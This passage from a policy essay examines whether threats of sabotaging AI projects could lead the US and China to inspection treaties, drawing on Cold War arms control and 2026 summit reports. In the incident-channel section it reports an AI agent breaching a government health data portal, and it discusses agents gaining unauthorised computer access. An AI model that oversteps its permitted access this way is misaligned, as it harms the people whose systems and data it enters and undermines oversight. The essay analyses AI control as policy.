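A third view is that threats destroy the trust a treaty would need. Rehman and colleagues suggest this when they call the threat "unilateral and coercive", as does Arnold when he expects a state that fears sabotage to hide its work. Iran's history offers some evidence for and against this view. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010, yet Iran accepted strict inspections in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. After the open bombing of 2025, Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors. Secret sabotage may therefore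 harm diplomacy less than bombing does, though one case cannot establish this.

### What an owner gains by admitting inspectors

Consider the owner of a harmless project. Let q be the chance that a rival attacks it by mistake, r the chance once inspectors are in place, and D the damage from an attack. Let I be the cost of inspection in lost secrets and delay. The owner gains by admitting inspectors when

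(q − r) × D > I

The case for thinking that deterrence leads to treaties is that inspections make a mistaken attack less likely, which gives the owner of a possible target a reason to accept them. For example, if inspections cut the chance of a mistaken attack from 20 to 2 per cent, and an attack would do 50 units of damage to the owner, they reduce its expected loss by 9 units. The owner should then accept any inspections that impose a burden of less than 9 units.

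A mild threat puts much less pressure on the owner to accept inspections. If the rival would only interfere quietly, causing the owner a loss of 10, inspections are worth only 1.8. The most believable threats of attack therefore give owners the least reason to open their data centres to inspectors.

The owner could also protect itself by hiding or hardening the project. If this reduced the danger as much as inspections would, and cost 5 rather than 8, the owner would prefer it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to rule out this option with "formal understandings" that neither state will fortify its data centres. Those understandings would themselves be an agreement, which the states would need before the threat could do much to bring about a larger one.

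None of this applies to owners with forbidden projects, who have every reason to refuse. Honest owners may also refuse because they want to protect their secrets, which makes refusal less useful as a warning.

### Where the argument becomes circular

The circularity that MIRI's David Abecassis finds in the claim that threats give states leverage has four steps:

1. A government wants inspections because it cannot tell from outside whether its rival has crossed the red line.
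2. To get them, it threatens sabotage if the rival crosses the line.
3. The rival takes this seriously only if it expects the government to notice.
4. The government cannot notice without the inspections it is trying to get.

This objection applies fully if the red line is an intelligence recursion, which leaves few traces outside the building where it happens. It hardly applies to the earlier red line that Abecassis prefers, such as a limit on the size of data centres, which satellites can check.

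A government could also threaten to act if its rival refuses inspectors, a trigger that is easy to see. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of threat "compellence", because it is meant to make the other side do something rather than refrain. Strategists generally think compellence is harder than deterrence, because the target has to give way in public.

The government would still have to choose what to attack, and without inspections it would not know which data centre matters. Abecassis considers whether it could instead threaten ordinary AI projects, or things unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspections.

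### Threats against other targets

Abecassis says this "seems unprecedented", but Iraq offers a partial precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations kept economic sanctions on the whole country, and Iraq could end them only by disarming under inspection. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them. Iraq did not let them return until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and the invasion went ahead in March 2003.

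The threat of invasion therefore got inspectors in, but their reports were still not believed. Abecassis anticipates this problem, writing that transparency gained through coercion "would also require the utmost scrutiny to be trusted". A rival that expects an attack whatever the inspectors find has little reason to admit them.

Iraq was also much weaker than the countries threatening it and had no nuclear weapons. China or the United States could respond to an attack on its power stations by striking the attacker's.

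Abecassis also suggests combining threats with inducements, such as a share of AI's benefits. The United States might offer China better access to chips in return for inspections. The chips on offer in November 2026 would have been a weak inducement. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own. More advanced chips would be a stronger inducement, but they would also speed up the projects the United States wanted to inspect.

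### Starting with partial intelligence

Hendrycks and Khoja reply more simply that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification". This would be circular only if a government could learn nothing about its rivals without inspections. In practice it can learn something, and a rival that thinks it has even a 30 per cent chance of being caught already has some reason to reassure its neighbours. Each concession would then give the government better information on which to base its next threat.

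This answers the logical objection, but the process could still stall. Suppose again that the owner of a harmless project faces a 20 per cent chance of a mistaken attack that would cause it a loss of 50. Declaring its sites brings a loss of 2 but lowers the chance of attack to 12 per cent, which cuts the expected loss from attack by 4. Admitting inspectors as well brings a further loss of 6 but lowers the chance to 2 per cent, which cuts the expected loss from attack by another 5. The owner will therefore declare its sites but refuse inspectors. If it had to take both steps or neither, it would take both, because together they bring a loss of 8 and prevent an expected loss of 9. On these invented figures, a government that asks for one step at a time gets less transparency than one that insists on both together.

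Another difficulty is that states would need about five years of serious effort, as Harack and colleagues judged, before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. A standoff based on espionage would have to hold at least that long, and each government would have to fund the work on verification while still preparing to sabotage the other.

### What the Cold War agreements show

The United States and the Soviet Union first based treaties on what each could monitor on its own. In the early 1960s they could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests would require. In 1963 they instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from outside the other's territory, and left underground testing legal.

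Spying had also damaged diplomacy. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and a summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later. By 1972 both countries had been photographing each other from space for about a decade, and that May they signed two agreements in Moscow that protected the practice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles both contained the promise not to interfere with satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

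These agreements suited monitoring by satellite. They counted launchers, mainly silos and submarine tubes, because nobody could count missiles in storage or the warheads inside them. The ban on concealment also let each country keep its existing building practices, including working under a roof. A similar promise for AI would stop a state from disguising a data centre's cooling equipment but would not require the state to show what the chips inside were computing.

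Satellites, unlike the U-2, could photograph a country without violating its airspace, and by 1972 each superpower depended on its own. Satellite photography of data centres is therefore a natural thing for a treaty to protect. Hacking an AI laboratory is much more like flying a U-2, and the intruder could also steal or damage the model.

Monitoring without consent helped to enforce the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied breaking the treaty until 1989, when it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty gave the United States a rule to judge the satellite evidence by and a commission in which to complain. The United States could wait because the radar was years from completion, but a government that finds a forbidden training run may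 have only weeks to act.

Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly interested in the ABM Treaty's purpose, which was to keep the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to retaliation, and they want states to keep AI projects vulnerable in the same way. The treaty allowed each country only two defended areas, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. The comparison works for underground data centres, because satellites can see the digging. It works less well for spare copies of a model or better network security, which can protect a project just as much but aren't visible to satellites. Only inspectors could check a promise not to use them. The ABM Treaty also lasted only as long as both sides wanted it, and the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences.

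The Open Skies Treaty went further, because members agreed to let foreign aircraft photograph their territory. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, and the Soviet Union rejected it as spying. States signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War ended, and it took effect ten years later. Staff from the observed country flew on board, and the treaty limited how much detail the cameras could record. American satellites already took sharper pictures, but members without satellites gained images they could share and discuss openly. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, as relations worsened.

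This history partly supports the claim that deterrence leads to treaties. Deterrence and spying came first, and spying let the superpowers sign agreements long before either would admit inspectors. But neither got these agreements by threatening to destroy the other's weapons programme. When they signed in 1972, both had arsenals that could survive an attack, and both wanted to limit an expensive arms race. The Open Skies treaty came after relations had improved.

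### How MIRI compares sabotage with a halt

In their 2025 research agenda for MIRI, Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, threats of sabotage keep AI development slow. In another, countries build an off-switch, which broadly means everything needed to stop dangerous AI on demand, and then use it to halt frontier development. The other two are an American race for dominance and a continuation of light regulation. The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of all four.

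| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off-switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

The ratings in the table are Barnett and Scher's judgements, not measurements, and they favour the halt. They cover the dangers within each scenario but not the chance that governments could bring it about. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt was not politically possible in 2025 and would delay AI's benefits. They also list the limited need for cooperation as an advantage of sabotage. A government that thinks a halt is unlikely to succeed could therefore accept every rating and still prepare for sabotage.

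Barnett and Scher warn that repeated sabotage may stop working, because each attack uses up a method and teaches the victim to defend against it. They suggest that states could make a standoff more stable by letting rivals monitor certain activities, or by dismantling data centres and chip factories to lengthen the breakout time. One of their precedents is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose members scrapped existing warships.

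Suppose a government needs 60 days to discover a forbidden training run by spying and another 30 to decide and act. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 29 days, before the government can act. Inspectors who noticed the run within 10 days would cut the total to 40 days, which is still too slow. If the states had agreed to keep every cluster below 10,000 chips, the run would take about 290 days, and the government could act in time even if it relied on spying.

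On these figures, smaller clusters help more than better monitoring, but the gain does not last. If the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, the run takes about 97 days after one year and 32 after two. To preserve the gain, the states would have to keep shrinking their clusters or restrict research into better methods. They would also need to know that nobody had hidden chips elsewhere.

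Automated AI research makes the problem harder. Barnett and Scher warn that if AI systems can already do this research, the breakout time may be very short even with little computing power. States might then have to delete their best models and return to weaker ones. A copy of a model is far easier to hide than a large weapon such as a battleship, so the deletion looks difficult to verify.

Barnett and Scher say that with better monitoring and longer breakout times, a standoff comes to resemble an off-switch, since each country watches the other's AI work closely and can stop it. The two positions therefore lead to a similar arrangement if deterrence goes as well as its supporters hope. They differ on whether states should begin with threats. They also differ on the danger of losing control, because Barnett and Scher fear that two countries might still rush to superintelligence for profit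 even if they no longer feared each other.

Some agreements would help under either approach. Barnett and Scher suggest early tracking of AI chips and an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They think states should soon agree to avoid secrecy, because a standoff and a halt may both be impossible if each country suspects the other of running a project it cannot detect.

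### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said one aim was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". Hendrycks had expected the great powers to cooperate on this kind of danger.

The first round of the US-China AI dialogue took place in the United States in September. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, says that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it as part of the two countries' existing trade talks. These officials can discuss chips and commercial risks, but an understanding about sabotage would also have to involve the people who run the intelligence services and armed forces.

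Xi visited Washington later that month. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government instead published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both. Both accounts describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". The difference is harmless if the American term covers all AI, as it seems to, but it could matter a great deal in an agreement that restricted only superintelligence.

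In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). United Daily News says the governments confirmed 27 November for the next round.

### What the incident channel could do

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collected experts' views on what the two countries might report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia had already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

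A channel like this could prevent one of the mistakes that critics of MAIM fear. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese data centre by accident, Beijing might take it for sabotage and retaliate. A quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack would offer the same explanation, so the channel would work best if the company could share its records.

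Triolo said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He expected the channel to last only if they could protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

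The United States and the Soviet Union took similar steps during the Cold War. They set up a hotline in June 1963, and in September 1971 they promised to tell each other about accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The first treaty limits on their arsenals came eight months later. The accident agreement did not cause those limits, which the two sides had been negotiating since 1969, but it shows that rivals can agree on how to handle accidents before they agree to limit their weapons.

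### How far official policy has gone

Trump and Xi reached a spoken understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. In the Chinese account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain "under human control". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

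The talks continued despite considerable mutual suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls. Bessent said that the leaders did not discuss the spying allegations surrounding Nvidia's former chief executive. That the talks continued is some evidence against the view that unfriendly acts make agreement impossible. However, export controls and alleged spying are much milder than sabotage, and the governments had agreed on very little. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An arrangement that depends on two leaders' friendship may not outlast them, whereas verification is meant to work even between governments that dislike each other.

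Nothing the two governments announced about AI at these meetings amounts to MAIM, because they announced no red line, no escalation ladder and no promise to leave data centres vulnerable. Either may have secret plans for sabotage, but a plan cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. The governments also announced no inspections and no funding for verification research. American legislators went somewhat further with the Chip Security Act, though it had not become law by early December and would cover only exported chips. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which leaves little room for an international inspectorate.

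Alexandr Wang, a co-author of MAIM and now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November warning that people could hardly keep control of AI systems that improved themselves without limits. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he wants the whole industry to leave its "default path". Wang added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than to self-improving AI. Even if every American company agreed, China would still need a way to check what their chips were doing.
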